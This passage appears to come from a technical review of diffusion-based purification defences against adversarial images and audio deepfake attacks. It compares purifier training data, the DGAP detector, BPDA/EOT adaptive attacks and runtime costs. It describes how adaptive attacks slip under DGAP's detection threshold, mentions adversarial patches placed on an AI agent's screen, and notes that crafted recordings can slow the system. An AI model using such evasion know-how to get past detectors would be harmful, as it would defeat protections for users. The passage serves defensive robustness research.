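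Two draws per step is also low, since Kassis and colleagues found that gradients for one CIFAR-10 image did not settle until about 64 draws. Using eight draws at the end of the longer attack made almost no difference, which is somewhat reassuring. Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive figures as upper bounds.

### Pictures unlike the training data

The product photos on the shop pages come from ImageNet, which was also used to train the diffusion model, so a purifier may do less well on photos from a real shop. An experiment by Du and colleagues suggests how much the training data can matter. They trained step-by-step purifiers on different image collections and placed each one before the same type of CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives accuracy under an exact-gradient attack at 8/255, with scores averaged over 50 draws.

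| Purifier's training images | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79 | 35.48 |
| CINIC-10 | 90.43 | 37.89 |
| Food | 82.75 | 7.65 |

The purifier trained on food lost only eight points of clean accuracy but most of its robustness, so a defender who tested it only on clean pictures would miss most of the damage. Du and colleagues take the CINIC-10 result as a sign that diverse training data can protect a classifier. But this test is mild, because CINIC-10 combines pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so that purifier had trained on the same type of picture it had to clean.

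Aerial, satellite and radar images differ from everyday photographs much more than CINIC-10 differs from CIFAR-10. The food result is a reason to retrain a purifier for such images and attack the whole system again before relying on it.

A patch, such as a printed sticker, can change a small area from black to white, whereas the ℓ∞ attacks in these studies make limited changes to many pixels. The noise in DiffPure's ImageNet tests has a standard deviation of about a quarter of the pixel range, which is too little to hide a large sticker, and the denoiser may well keep the sticker as part of the scene. Lin and colleagues cite attacks that place image patches on an agent's screen, but they test only ℓ∞ perturbations, so their results do not carry over to patches.

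### Fake speech and the return of BPDA

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) applies diffusion purification to sound to protect detectors of artificial speech. The method converts each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and purifies that picture with an image diffusion model fine-tuned on 55,001 spectrogram sections. The training data include both real and fake speech because a purifier trained only on real speech might erase the traces that reveal a fake.

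The DGAP method first purifies a recording lightly. If the detector's score then drops sharply towards "fake", DGAP purifies the original recording much more strongly. Otherwise, it passes the original on unchanged.

Kayhan and Yan measure the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects real speech as often as it accepts fakes. For AASIST, one of three detectors, an ℓ∞ attack raised this rate to 61.92% without a defense and to 4.25% with the purifier DGAP. The attacker in that test did not know about the purifier.

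For the adaptive test, Kayhan and Yan used BPDA with EOT because backpropagation through the denoising steps takes so much computation. They attacked 120 fake recordings, using 20 steps with eight draws per step, and used 120 real recordings for comparison. Even this shortcut needs 160 runs of the defense per fake, which would take up to about two hours on their graphics card if the runs were sequential and all triggered strong purification.

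With DGAP, the error rate for AASIST rose to 25.00%, compared with 26.67% with DiffPure and 16.67% with simple quantization of the sound values. On another detector, RawGAT-ST, DGAP had the lowest error rate, 13.33%. The attack succeeded largely by keeping the score change just below the threshold. On AASIST, DGAP flagged 93.0% of attacks designed without knowledge of the defense but only 33.3% of adaptive ones.

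BPDA was a weak attack on image purifiers, so the 25.00% error rate is a lower bound, and exact gradients might raise it considerably. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more attack steps or draws could widen the gap.

### Time per decision

On an A100 card, Fu and colleagues purified an image in 1.1 seconds with DiffCAP and 2.3 seconds with DiffPure. A defense that combines several draws takes longer. The totals in the table are the times per draw that Lin and colleagues measured on H100 cards, multiplied by the number of draws used for their accuracy figures. They assume that the draws run one after another.

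| Purifier and input | Seconds per draw | Draws | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4, shop page | 1.05 | 4 | 4.2 |
| DC-4, TextVQA photo | 1.41 | 20 | 28 |
| DC with 200 steps, shop page | 45.57 | 4 | 182 |
| SSNI, shop page | 12.35 | 10 | 124 |
| DiffCAP, shop page | 0.57 | 8 | 4.6 |

DC-4 was about as accurate as the 200-step version on shop pages, both without an attack and under attacks designed without knowledge of the purifier, so most of those steps are unnecessary there. Purification takes 4.2 seconds per page, or about two minutes for an agent that reads 30 pages. Running the draws in parallel would shorten this.

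DGAP takes longer on audio. On an RTX A6000, it took 8 to 15 seconds to process an ordinary recording, depending on the detector, and 31 to 52 seconds to process an attacked one. An attacker could therefore slow the system down by sending recordings that trigger strong purification, even if the detector classifies them all correctly.
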